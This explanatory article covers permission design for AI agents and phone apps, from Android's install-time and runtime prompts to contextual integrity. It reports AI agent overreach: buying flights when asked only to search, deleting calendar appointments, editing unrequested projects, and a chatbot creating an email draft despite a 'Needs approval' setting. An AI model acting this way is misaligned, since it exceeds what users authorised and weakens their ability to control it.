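# When an AI agent should ask for access, and how context should decide

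## How an AI agent gets access

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions such as reading a calendar, sending an email or running a command. A language model can only produce text on its own. Tools can let it spend its user's money or delete her files, so someone has to decide which tools the agent may use, on which data, and when it should stop and ask.

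Computer systems have long handled such decisions through permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a permission as one specific operation or access that a policy allows, such as reading the calendar for June. A user who hands a task to an agent also gives it a grant, which is part of her own authority under stated conditions. An approval is her explicit yes to a sensitive step or to a larger grant. A permission prompt is a message asking her to allow or deny one access or action, such as a phone app's request for her location.

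AI agents require many more permission decisions than phone apps do, and researchers have begun to automate some of them. A learned permission policy is a rule for when to allow access, deny it or ask, which a model infers from people's past answers, traits or statements. Such a policy may apply a person's wishes to hundreds of small cases that she would never have judged one by one, but it may also replace her judgement with a guess without her noticing. It is unsettled whether these policies leave people with more control or less.

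### One request, from the user to the airline

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses flight booking as its running example. Its agent consists of a language model, a system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions), a memory that holds past conversations and user data, and a set of tools. When a user types "book my flight", the agent first works out that it needs a travel reservation tool and some facts about the traveller, such as her name and date of birth. It then plans to search for flights, supply payment details and make the booking. It takes the dates and cities from her request and her name and date of birth from memory, and passes them to the reservation tool. Some agents stop at this point to ask for a card number, while others already have one.

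Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how the program that runs the agent connects to a server, requests a list of the server's tools, and later sends a call to whichever tool the agent has picked. No central authority checks that a tool's name and description cover everything it does, but software placed between the agent and the server can inspect each call before passing it on.

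In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) built a checkpoint that intercepts an agent's calls and tested it on a flight booking that used an Outlook calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent could not read the calendar for June 2026 until the user granted read access for that month. That permission did not let the agent read July or add an event on 29 June. Read access to flight data let the agent search Expedia, but booking flight DL 1847 and reading the credit card each required a further permission, so a simple booking took four grants. Sharma and Grossman triggered the blocked requests on purpose, so their test shows that the checkpoint works but not how often an agent would make such requests unprompted.

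### Four moments for asking

An agent can first get access when the user connects a service. Before the agent can reach her calendar, for example, she signs in with the calendar's provider and approves a list of permissions. This is close to install-time permission, where the user grants access all at once, before she first uses the software. She may have little choice about which permissions to grant. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, a user who links Google apps and leaves some of the requested permissions unticked has to go back and select all of them.

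An agent can also ask for access at first use. Access that the user decides on while the software is running is called runtime permission. Phones settled on a form of it called ask-on-first-use, which prompts only once per app and data type and then reuses the answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes something similar for Claude in shared work channels. The first time a task needs one of the user's connectors (her linked services), a prompt appears that only she can see. In the flight example, the prompt would appear when the agent first turned to her calendar, after she had typed the request and could see why the calendar mattered.

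Asking at every use is stricter. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes a browser extension in which "Allow this action" permits only one action, so the next one on the same site brings a new prompt. Searching for flights, choosing a seat and paying would each need a click. The neighbouring button allows all further actions on that site, so a traveller in a hurry has an obvious reason to press it instead.

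Finally, the agent may act without prompting the user. A standing rule may already cover the action. Such a rule is an allow, ask or never instruction set in advance for a whole kind of action. The agent may be working in a sandbox, a closed environment where it needs no approval. A second AI model, called a reviewing model, may allow or block the action in place of the user. There may also be no check at all. Sharma and Grossman's prototype includes a mode called YOLO, in which a language model writes whatever permission the agent lacks and the agent tries again. They regard it as insecure, apart from the log it leaves.

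One booking can pass through several of these moments, and a strict setting at one does not undo a loose setting at an earlier one. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that the "always ask" setting and its alternatives do not change what the provider has granted. A user who chooses "always ask" has still given the connection access to her mailbox, and the setting controls only when ChatGPT uses that access.

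### Why the older models strain

Install-time permission works if somebody can list the necessary accesses beforehand. Wu and colleagues point out that this is often impossible for an agent, because its behaviour is decided while it runs. For example, whether the booking requires a passport number depends on which flight the agent finds. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue more generally in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that no user can specify every permission at the start, because new sub-goals appear during a task, outside conditions change and the agent has to plan again.

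A task also has no fixed list of needs, even in hindsight. To find suitable dates, the agent could read the traveller's calendar or simply ask her, and only the first plan requires calendar access. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to compare plans before requesting anything. In their notation, A(π) is the set of permissions that a plan π requires, and G is the set the user has already granted. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should look for one where A(π) ⊆ G, meaning that the user has already granted every permission the plan requires. It should propose a larger grant, or a more modest result, only if it finds no such plan. Because an agent may have to look at some data before it can tell which plans are workable, Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration first.

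Runtime prompts avoid the need to predict, but agents generate too many of them. A phone app uses only a handful of resources, while an agent can use far more. Wu and colleagues note that well-known earlier work on permissions for voice assistants and similar software covered only 15 types of data, whereas their own 65 example requests to an agent, across 21 tools, involved 142. Programmers face the same problem with actions. Wang and colleagues report that asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to refactor a program's login module can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file change, command and outside call.

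People who see many similar prompts pay less attention to them, an effect called habituation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that it was common among software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the survey questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and the real decline in attention is probably larger.

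### Reading, acting and what the user meant

Access to data and permission to act are different things, and some products let people set them separately. Anthropic lets administrators of company accounts allow Claude to search and summarise email but not send it. The distinction is harder to draw when an agent passes data on. As Zhou and Zhang observe, access to a document does not necessarily include authority to transmit it. Retrieving a passport number from memory is a separate step from sending it to a reservation tool, because the tool may belong to a company the traveller has never heard of.

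An agent's permissions can also allow actions that its user did not intend. Sharma and Grossman give the example of someone who asks an agent to find a good flight and discovers that it has bought one. Another user asks an agent to make room in her calendar, and it deletes her appointments. A checkpoint can stop the purchase if the first user has granted only read access, but it cannot stop the deletions if the second has granted write access to that week so that the agent could move a meeting. A developer told Salerno and colleagues about a similar case, in which the developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked for changes to one project. The agent changed other projects as well, which its permissions allowed.

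Overreach is the usual term for an agent's action beyond what the user's task authorised. Yan divides it into action overreach, such as phoning the airport when nobody requested a call, and data overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with the trip's budget. Both can look helpful, which is partly why people allow them.

The flight supplies examples of the other errors too.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
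|---|---|---|
| Over-permissioning | Granting access that the task does not need | The user shares her passport number for a domestic flight that does not require it |
| Under-permissioning | Withholding access that the task does need | She refuses to share her date of birth, and the tool cannot complete the booking |
| Overreach | An agent's action beyond what the user's task authorised | The agent adds $12 of travel insurance that she never requested |
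| Habituation | The loss of attention that comes from seeing many similar prompts | After ten harmless prompts she approves the eleventh, a payment, unread |
| False grant | Allowing where the right answer was to deny | A checkpoint lets the agent buy a $25 lounge pass outside the task |
| False denial | Blocking where the right answer was to allow | The checkpoint blocks payment for the flight itself |

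Yan tested a language model that sorts tools by their consequences, given only each tool's name, description and expected inputs. With a simulated "never" rule in force, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule covered (false grants) and stopped 4% of the tools it did not cover (false denials). A false denial usually causes annoyance or delay, but after a false grant the agent may already have spent money.

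Both terms assume there is a right answer, but researchers define it differently. Wu and colleagues compare people's choices with a list of the data each tool needs. Yan separates whether the task required an action from whether the person wanted the agent to take it without asking. For example, booking a taxi to the airport may be part of the task, but the traveller may still want to see the fare first. In contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, the right answer depends on the norms of the setting in which information moves.

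### What researchers propose and what companies sell

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, July 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. It leaves out proposals that apply one policy to all users, because users' needs differ. For example, a developer could block passport details from going to any website except those of recognised airlines. This would frustrate a traveller who books through a specialist agency, and it would still let airlines receive the passport number of a traveller who wants nobody to have it.

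Their taxonomy covers three stages of a policy. Specification is how a user states what she wants. Six proposals let her write ordinary sentences, while five don't let her state a policy and instead predict one from her request and its context. The rest have her choose from fixed options, label data as public or private, write formal rules, or, in one case, supply program code. Derivation turns her statement into the policy the system uses internally. If she writes that only airlines may receive her passport number, some systems keep the sentence as is, others translate it by a fixed procedure, and others have a language model compile it into a rule, which may not match what she had in mind. Enforcement checks the agent's actions against the policy while it runs. Ordinary code can compare each outgoing call with the rule, a language model can judge whether the call complies, or the system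 can ask the user to decide.

Twelve of the proposals try to save the user effort, eleven base their policies on formal methods, and twelve enforce their policies without relying on a language model to decide. None fully achieves all three.

Michael and Roesner tested the commercial agents in late May and early June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between burdensome approvals and automated ones they could barely inspect. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that came under a permission policy, and users could not give it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and accessed Gmail freely. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a visible switch for automatic review, off by default, but it applied to every tool in the session.

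The most troubling case was the Claude chatbot. With email drafts set to "Needs approval", it created a draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the log entry is solid. Users could not turn the behaviour off without cutting Claude's access to the tool. The case is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Wang and colleagues, who looked at 21 production systems as of April 2026, that none relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

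The sample is small, just five closed products observed from the outside over a few weeks, and some of the details are out of date. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* now lists settings between the extremes that let a user allow only reading, or only "low-risk" actions. Under the second setting, OpenAI presumably decides which actions are low-risk.

Products were generally better than proposals at letting people change their minds, but old sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept their access to a folder, and the user could not withdraw it within the app. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others update their policy whenever the user allows or denies something, and she cannot prevent or reverse the update. Under such a design, a permission she granted in a hurry at the airline's checkout could still affect how the agent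 handles her bookings a year later.

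## Android's move from install-time lists to runtime prompts

The question of when to ask for access arose for phone apps more than a decade before it arose for AI agents. Android, Google's phone operating system, is a useful case because Google changed its answer several times and researchers measured how people responded.

### One list, accepted whole

In Android's early years, developers listed the permissions an app needed in a file packaged with it, and users saw the list once, just before installing. In Google's store, then called the Android Market, pressing "Download" opened a second page that grouped the permissions under large headings such as "Your personal information". Each heading had smaller labels under it, such as "read contact data", and tapping a label opened a longer explanation. Users had to accept all the permissions or cancel the installation. Once installed, the app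 could use anything on the list at any time.

Google did not review apps then, so the permission list was the main warning a user got. Android's designers asked only at installation because they feared frequent prompts would teach people to press OK without reading.

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether people read and understood the list. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps and rewarded with a free song. The next month they interviewed 25 more in a coffee shop. The interviewers hid their interest in security and asked participants to install a coupon app on their own phones while describing what they were doing. Once participants had passed the permissions page, the interviewers asked them what had been on it.

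In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the interviews, 4 of 24 people looked at them. Another ten knew the page listed permissions but ignored the list, and the last ten had never noticed it. Three of those who ignored it said they used to look but had stopped, which fits habituation, since about 90% of apps showed such warnings. The interview figure is imprecise because the sample was small (the 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 37%), but unlike the survey figure, it does not depend on people's memory.

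Few people understood what they were accepting. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. The marking was strict, and about half of all answers contained at least one correct choice. Many of the errors came from the headings Android used to group permissions. Android put the permission to place phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card, almost as many as the 30 who knew it allowed calls.

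The interviewers also asked participants whether an app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. Even a participant with some experience writing Android apps got it wrong. To be sure that an app cannot send texts, a user has to know that texting requires a separate permission and notice that the list lacks it.

In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had abandoned an installation because of permissions. When interviewers asked for details, only five of 25 participants could give any, and two of those five understood hardly any of the permissions they were shown. Only two of the 25 had paid attention to permissions, understood them and acted on them. Felt and colleagues thought that even a small expert minority might protect everyone else by writing reviews, which most participants read.

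### Choosing how to ask

The same year, an overlapping group proposed an alternative (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012). *How to Ask For Permission* treats human attention as a finite resource that all apps share, so habituation to one app's warnings carries over to the next app's. On this view, a platform should ask for users' attention only for permissions with severe consequences, and should avoid interrupting what they are doing.

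Platforms at the time mostly used a single method for everything. Android put 124 permissions into install-time lists, while Apple's iOS showed runtime prompts for just two. The proposal was to choose a method separately for each permission, by asking these questions in order:

1. Can the user undo the action with little effort, as with a change of volume? If so, grant the permission automatically.
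2. If an app abused the permission, would the result be merely annoying, like a phone that keeps vibrating? If so, grant it automatically.
3. Did the user start the action herself? If so, use a trusted interface element, meaning a button or menu that the operating system controls and the app cannot alter.
4. Can the user change the action, for example by sharing two photo albums instead of all of them? If so, again use a trusted element.
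5. Must the app be able to act later without her immediate approval? If so, warn her at installation. If not, show a runtime prompt.

A security app that deletes the text messages on a stolen phone needs approval in advance, because the owner won't have the phone to answer a prompt. For permissions granted automatically, such as changing the wallpaper, the phone should instead record which app last made a change, so that an annoyed user can undo it and remove the app.

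Felt and colleagues applied the procedure to 83 smartphone permissions, after asking 3,115 smartphone users which abuses would bother them. They assigned 55% to automatic grants, 23% to trusted elements, 16% to runtime prompts and 6% to install-time warnings. They then went through the 20 most popular free iPhone apps and found that a user would see an average of 0.25 runtime prompts per app. Prompts could therefore be rare, but they did not test whether people would read rare prompts more carefully.

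They also warned against offering developers two ways to get the same permission. Android already had a trusted screen for sending texts, but developers often preferred the install-time permission, sometimes because they wanted to design their own screens.

### Pressing the button as permission

In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues describe a system they built in which the operating system draws trusted elements inside apps. For example, a photo app leaves space on its screen for the operating system to draw a camera button. When the user presses it, the system takes one picture and passes it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it cannot take a second picture later. For video, pressing the record button starts the access and pressing it again ends it. No prompt appears, because pressing the button already shows what the user wants.

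The design depends on the user meaning to press the button. The system therefore activates a button only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, which stops an app from sliding it under a finger already coming down. It also ignores clicks generated by software. An app can still trick the user, as in Roesner and colleagues' example of a noughts and crosses game whose circles are really location buttons.

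A more basic objection is that many legitimate accesses have no button. A weather app checks the user's location every few hours, and an antivirus app scans text messages as they arrive. Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps and found 143 uses of sensitive resources:

| How the access came about | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|
| The user had just done something that called for it | 62% |
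| It followed a schedule, such as a regular backup | 8% |
| It required permanent access | 8% |
| It served advertising or another secondary purpose | 8% |
| Unknown | 14% |

For scheduled accesses, they proposed a button that lets the user set the times or places in advance. They concluded that with this and similar measures, only five of the 100 apps needed permanent access.

*How to Ask For Permission* describes cases where even camera access doesn't follow a button press. A cycling app may take a photo at regular distances along a ride, and an app that previews a sepia filter has to process the image before the user presses anything. Tying access to a button press works even less well for AI agents, since most of their accesses don't correspond to anything the user pressed.

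### Ask-on-first-use in Android 6

With Android 6, in 2015, Google stopped listing sensitive permissions at installation and required apps to request them while running. The Android Open Source Project calls these permissions "dangerous" and defines them as giving access to private data or control over the device. The phone still granted lower-risk permissions, such as setting the wallpaper, at installation, without asking the user.

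Android's runtime prompts followed the ask-on-first-use model, which iPhones already had. An approval lasted until the user changed it in the settings, and users could now refuse one permission and keep the app. Felt and colleagues had advised against such individual choices until people understood permissions better, arguing that they would complicate the screens without giving users more control. But a runtime prompt, unlike an install-time list, can appear just as the user tries to send a voice message, when the reason for requesting the microphone is obvious. Developers control the timing, however, and some apps ask as soon as they open.

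A problem with ask-on-first-use is that one answer covers very different situations. Suppose a user taps the button that centres a map on her position and allows the app to access her location. Before Android 10, this grant automatically included access in the background, according to Google's Android Developers guide *Request runtime permissions*. The app could therefore track her for the rest of the day while the phone sat in her pocket, even though she had allowed access only to find her way.

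Roesner and colleagues had already criticized iPhones for this, arguing that prompts shown only the first time offer little more protection than an install-time list. Researchers later measured how often apps use data out of users' sight and how well a user's first answer predicts later ones.

### Later repairs, and Android today

Google has since narrowed what a single approval covers. Android 10 made background location a separate permission and let users allow location only while they were using an app. Android 11 added an "Only this time" option for location, the microphone and the camera. With that option, the app keeps access while it is on screen and for a short time afterwards. The user gets a new prompt the next time she opens the app and needs the feature. An app that starts a visible background service, such as turn-by-turn navigation, can keep access until the service stops.

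Permissions can also expire. Android 11 withdraws sensitive permissions from apps the user hasn't opened for a few months, and Google (2021) announced that it would extend this to phones running Android 6 or later from that December. Expiry helps only with forgotten apps, so a torch app that someone opens every week can keep reading her contacts indefinitely if she once allowed it to.

Refusals can also last. According to Android Developers, after a user taps "Deny" more than once for the same permission, the app can no longer show her that prompt. This protects her from nagging, but she may not realise that her second refusal blocks later prompts.

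Android 17, the current version, reached Google's Pixel phones on 16 June 2026 (Android Authority, *Android 17 stable is officially rolling out to Google Pixels*, 2026). It includes a location button much like the one proposed in 2012. The system draws the button, but developers can adjust its colours and shape and pick its label from a fixed list. *Redefining Location Privacy* (Clifford and Rulhania, 2026) explains Google's reasoning that people choose more clearly when they decide at the moment they act.

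After pressing the button, the user must still approve a pop-up asking whether the app may have her precise location, according to Android Authority. Her approval lasts until she closes the app, and she gets no further prompts during that session. Android Developers' *Request session-based location access with the location button* adds that Google Play requires the button for apps that target Android 17 and need location only for a session. On older versions of Android, the button brings up the ordinary prompt.

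Android 17 also has a contact picker that lets a user share two or three entries from her address book. According to Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17*, earlier versions had no system-wide way to do this, so an app that needed one phone number could ask for all of them. Android now combines automatic grants, trusted elements and runtime prompts, as *How to Ask For Permission* recommended 14 years earlier.

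### How people answer prompts

The largest body of evidence on how people respond to runtime prompts comes from Cao, Xia and colleagues' *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (2021). Their app ran in the background on people's own phones for 30 days, recorded each permission decision and sometimes followed it with a short survey. Between November 2019 and May 2020, 1,719 people in ten countries and regions completed the study, making 36,152 decisions.

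Participants denied 16.7% of requests. The denial rate was 30% for the microphone, 25% for the calendar, 15% for location and 12% for storage. Among the nine places the researchers compared, it ranged from 12% in the United States to 25% in Argentina. The participants had clicked on an online advertisement and agreed to be paid $10 to let an app monitor them, so people who guard their data closely are probably underrepresented.

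Most of the reasons concerned what the app was for. Participants' reasons for granting a permission included wanting a feature that needed it (37% of the grants they explained), believing the app would not work otherwise (25%) and trusting the developer (23%). The most common reasons for denying one were that they could grant it later (27%), that they did not use the feature (25%) and that the app should not need it (23%). Fewer said they just wanted the prompt to go away, although that is awkward to admit in a survey.

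Participants denied 12.2% of the requests they had expected and 26.9% of those they had not. The difference remained when Cao and colleagues accounted for country, education, type of permission and other factors. In their model, the odds of a denial were about 3.4 times as high for unexpected requests (*e* raised to the coefficient, 1.216). Even so, people granted nearly three quarters of the requests they had not expected. They also reported their expectations after deciding, so some may have adjusted what they reported to fit their decision.

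The results give some support to asking at runtime. When participants installed an app, they were poor at predicting what it would request, and most of the requests they expected never came. They often had a better idea by the time a prompt appeared. In a quarter of the cases where the researchers had recorded a participant's expectations at both points, the participant had not foreseen the request at installation but expected it when it appeared.

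Explanations seemed to reduce denials too, but the measured rates leave out many refusals. People denied 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation from the app and 15.4% of those without one. Some apps show their explanation first, with a "Not now" button, and never trigger the system's prompt if the user presses it. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals and excluded them from their denial rates. Adding them to the roughly 1,800 explained requests that did reach a decision would raise the denial rate for explained requests to more than a quarter. Explanations may therefore have moved many refusals to an earlier screen, where the phone did not record them.

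Such answers are also difficult to train a model on because a recorded yes or no leaves out much of what the person meant. Participants said they would have preferred to give the permission temporarily for 24% of the grants they were asked about. When Android 10 offered a limited option for location, its users chose it for two thirds of their grants. Some participants who denied a permission planned to reconsider later.

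People who grant most permission requests may still care about privacy. Of the 1,027 participants who made more than ten decisions, 296 scored high on a questionnaire about privacy concerns yet denied requests less often than average. Participants with high scores were also somewhat better at anticipating requests. Cao and colleagues suspect that some of them choose their apps carefully and then have little reason to refuse. A permission policy trained only on their answers to prompts could wrongly predict that they are willing to share in general, even with apps they would never have installed.

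## Contextual integrity and the study of 36 phones

Most people would distinguish between an app reading their location to find a bus stop and the same app reading it at three in the morning, but a single Android approval once covered both. Researchers who want permission systems to reflect such differences often start from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity.

### The five parts of a flow

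Nissenbaum introduced the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public. A street camera mostly records what passers-by could see anyway, so anyone who equates privacy with secrecy has little reason to object to it. She borrowed the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life consists of separate spheres with their own rules, and argued that some of those rules govern information.

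The 2004 article describes two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness cover what people may reveal in a given setting. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of patients, who tell doctors about their physical condition but not their salary. Norms of distribution cover whether the recipient may pass the information on.

In her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum combined the two into a single "informational norm" with five parameters. These are the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which information passes from sender to recipient. Information may pass in confidence, with the subject's consent, for money, because the law requires it or because the recipient needs to know.

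Each norm belongs to a context, such as health care, education or voting, which has its own roles, activities and purposes. A context is not the same as a place, so doctors owe their patients confidentiality on the telephone as well as in the surgery.

Suppose a laboratory sends a patient's blood test result to her doctor in confidence. Changing one parameter at a time gives very different flows:

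| Parameter | Original | Changed to | Does the new flow fit ordinary medical norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Her doctor | Her employer | No |
| Recipient | Her doctor | Her health insurer | It depends on the country and on what she agreed to when she took out the policy |
| Sender | The laboratory | A colleague who saw the letter on her desk | No, even though the doctor learns nothing new |
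| Subject | The patient | Her sister | Only if the doctor treats the sister too |
| Type of information | Blood test result | Salary | No |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | The doctor may tell anyone | No |

The insurer is the hardest case because the answer also depends on the transmission principle. Receiving the result with a claim the patient has filed is different from buying it to set her premium. Nissenbaum therefore insists that a norm must specify all five parameters. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she cites two large surveys she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people judged short descriptions of information flows. Respondents paid attention to all five parameters, and when a description left one out, different people filled the gap differently.

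Permission prompts usually omit the conditions on a flow of information. When a game requests the phone's location, the prompt names the recipient and the type of information, and the subject is obvious. But it usually doesn't state whether the game may collect the location only during play, or whether it may sell the data. Two users who both press "Allow" may therefore expect quite different flows.

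Consent also has a smaller role in the theory than in most permission systems. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015), Nissenbaum treats control by the subject as only one of many transmission principles. A mortgage applicant signs a waiver letting the bank get her credit report, but the waiver covers only that report and that bank. In other cases the subject's consent is irrelevant, as when tax authorities require people to report their earnings.

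Five parameters may be too few. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth, for what the recipient does with the information, and she wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded. The addition would matter a great deal for phones, because a bus app can use the same location reading to find the nearest stop or to choose an advertisement.

### Testing a practice that breaks the norms

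When a new practice changes one of the parameters, Nissenbaum calls it a prima facie violation of contextual integrity, meaning it counts as wrong unless someone can justify it. To find such violations, an analyst describes the new flow, identifies the context, fills in the parameters and compares the result with the established norms.

On its own, this test would condemn every departure from custom, including welcome ones. Nissenbaum calls this part of the theory "inherently conservative" in the 2010 book and adds an evaluation that can justify a new practice if it is morally better than the old one. The 2019 article divides this evaluation into three layers, which can be applied to a laboratory that starts sending blood test results to employers.

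The first layer concerns the interests of the people affected. Employers could plan for sick leave, while a patient might lose a promotion. The second concerns moral and political values such as fairness and freedom, and the new flow gives employers more power over their staff. The third concerns the purposes of the context itself. A practice that drives patients away from doctors defeats the purpose of health care, whatever employers gain. Patients who fear that their results will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid tests, which endangers their own health and sometimes other people's.

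The third layer can also justify sharing information against the patient's wishes. If her blood test reveals an infectious disease, the laboratory may have to report it to public health officials. Nissenbaum accepts this departure from confidentiality because containing disease is one of the aims of health care.

Sometimes there is no norm to compare an information flow with. In *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider call this a lacuna and require the same evaluation as for a breach. Phone apps produce many lacunae. For instance, there is no established custom for whether a torch app may list nearby Wi-Fi networks.

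Nissenbaum starts by favouring established norms because she presumes that they represent a settled compromise among many interests. She acknowledges the objection that practices often last because they suit powerful people. She replies that the evaluation is as likely as any other method to expose such cases, but she offers little argument for this.

### What a computer can check

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2006) expresses part of the theory in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Each norm allows or forbids a transfer of information, and temporal logic lets the norm refer to events before and after the transfer.

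A rule from American health privacy law, which Nissenbaum quotes in her 2019 article, shows why order matters. A hospital may disclose psychotherapy notes to the patient only if the patient's psychiatrist has approved it beforehand. In simplified notation, the rule is

G (disclose → O approve)

where G means "at every moment" and O means "at some earlier moment". A record of events breaks the rule if it contains a disclosure with no approval before it. A plain list of who may open which file could not express this, because the right answer changes once the psychiatrist has approved.

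When norms are written in this form, standard algorithms can check whether an action complies, work out what duties it creates for later, and check whether an organisation's own policy agrees with the law. Barth and colleagues report that their language can express many of the privacy rules in three American laws, which cover health records, children's data online and financial records. But somebody has to write the norms first, and the algorithms cannot check whether a norm is good.

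### A week with 36 modified phones

Few such norms are written down for phone apps. For *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) recorded what apps did on people's phones and then asked the owners what they thought of it. Two of the researchers, Serge Egelman and David Wagner, had worked on *How to Ask For Permission*. The interviews covered the 12 permissions, including access to location, text messages and browser history, for which that paper had recommended runtime prompts.

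In October 2014 the researchers advertised on Craigslist for a study of how people use smartphones, without mentioning privacy. They lent 40 people a phone with a modified version of Android 4.1.1, moved over their SIM cards and apps, and asked them to use it as their own for a week. Thirty-six did so and returned the phone. The software logged requests for anything protected by an Android permission, along with whether the app was visible, whether the screen was on and which apps the participant had just been using.

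The phones took occasional screenshots when an app used one of the 12 permissions, and at the end of the week participants answered questions about 10 to 15 of their own screenshots. The researchers had wanted to question people at the moment of each access, but feared this would keep them thinking about security all week. For each screenshot, participants said what they had been doing and guessed, from five options, what the app had accessed. After learning the right answer, they rated how much they had expected the access on a scale from 1 to 5, and said whether they would have prevented it and why. The last 25 participants also answered questions about requests that apps had made while the screen was off.

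### Mostly out of sight

The phones logged 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. Of these, 75.1% (the sum of the first three rows below) came from apps that gave the user no sign that they were running.

| State of the app at the time of the request | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Running while the screen was off | 60.0% |
| Running as a hidden background service | 14.4% |
| In the background after the user switched to another app | 0.7% |
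| In the background with some sign of it, such as music or a notification | 12.9% |
| On the screen and in use | 12.0% |

These shares make apps look more intrusive than they were, because many requests were trivial. Hidden apps checked whether the phone had a network connection about once every three seconds. Screens are also off 94% of the time, according to earlier research that Wijesekera and colleagues cite, so apps made fewer requests per hour with the screen off than with it on.

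Requests under the 12 permissions exposed sensitive data 5,111 times per person per day, or about once every 17 seconds, and apps made 77% of these requests out of the user's sight. Most of the data was location. Android displayed an icon when an app used the GPS sensor, but apps usually worked out the phone's position by other means, such as nearby Wi-Fi networks, so the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

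Wijesekera and colleagues rejected prompting users for every request, since no one could answer a prompt every 17 seconds. They also rejected ask-on-first-use, since a user's first answer would have to cover all the hidden requests that followed.

### What people would have blocked

Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one of the requests they reviewed. Of the 423 requests with screenshots, they would have blocked 149, or 35%. That rate can't be applied to all 27 million requests, because the researchers picked the 423 for variety and only from sensitive permissions. Also, saying "block" in a survey has no effect on the phone, whereas blocking a real request may disable a feature. In Cao and colleagues' later study, people denied real prompts less than half as often.

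Participants gave two main reasons for blocking. In 53% of cases, they thought the request had nothing to do with what the app was for. One participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." In about a third of cases, they considered the data too private, whether or not the app needed it. When they would have allowed a request, the usual reason (71%) was that the app needed the data to work.

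Participants would have blocked more requests from apps in the background (43%) than from apps they could see (29%). They also found the background requests less expected, rating them 3.0 on average, compared with 3.4 for requests from visible apps. They would have blocked about half of the requests made with the screen off, but the difference from requests made with the screen on was not statistically significant.

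This is probably because people infer why an app needs data from what they are doing with it. A person looking at a map can see why the map needs her location. But when one participant was playing solitaire while a music app scanned for Wi-Fi networks, nothing on the screen suggested a reason. Participants correctly guessed what a visible app had accessed 44% of the time, compared with 29% for background apps and 20% expected by chance.

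Wijesekera and colleagues fitted statistical models to the participants' answers. For requests made with the screen on, the type of permission, and so the type of data requested, added nothing useful once the model included the participant, the app and its visibility. This agrees with Nissenbaum's view that no list of "sensitive" information can settle privacy questions alone. The type of permission did improve the model for requests made with the screen off, when participants had fewer other cues to judge by.

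### Shared norms and one person's expectations

Wijesekera and colleagues describe a privacy violation as a use of data that defies users' expectations, and they let the user decide what is appropriate. But Nissenbaum's norms belong to a context, not an individual. A patient who would happily publish her blood tests does not weaken medical confidentiality, and a patient who objects to the reporting of infectious diseases does not make that reporting wrong.

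There is still a good case for using expectations as a proxy. In the 2010 book, Nissenbaum describes privacy as a right to live in a world where our expectations about information are mostly met. In 2015 she wrote that informational norms model privacy expectations, and that surprise and annoyance are signs that someone has broken a norm. The phone study fits this pattern, since participants gave an average expectation rating of 3.2 to the requests they would have allowed and 2.3 to those they would have blocked. Researchers can also measure surprise even when the norms for something as new as a phone app may not exist yet.

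However, "expect" can mean either "predict" or "feel entitled to". Rail passengers may expect a late train without finding it acceptable. Similarly, someone who knows how free games make money may expect one to sell her location, and would rate the access 5 out of 5 for how expected it was. A phone that asked only about unexpected requests would never ask her about it. As the practice spread and more people came to expect it, the phone would ask fewer of them.

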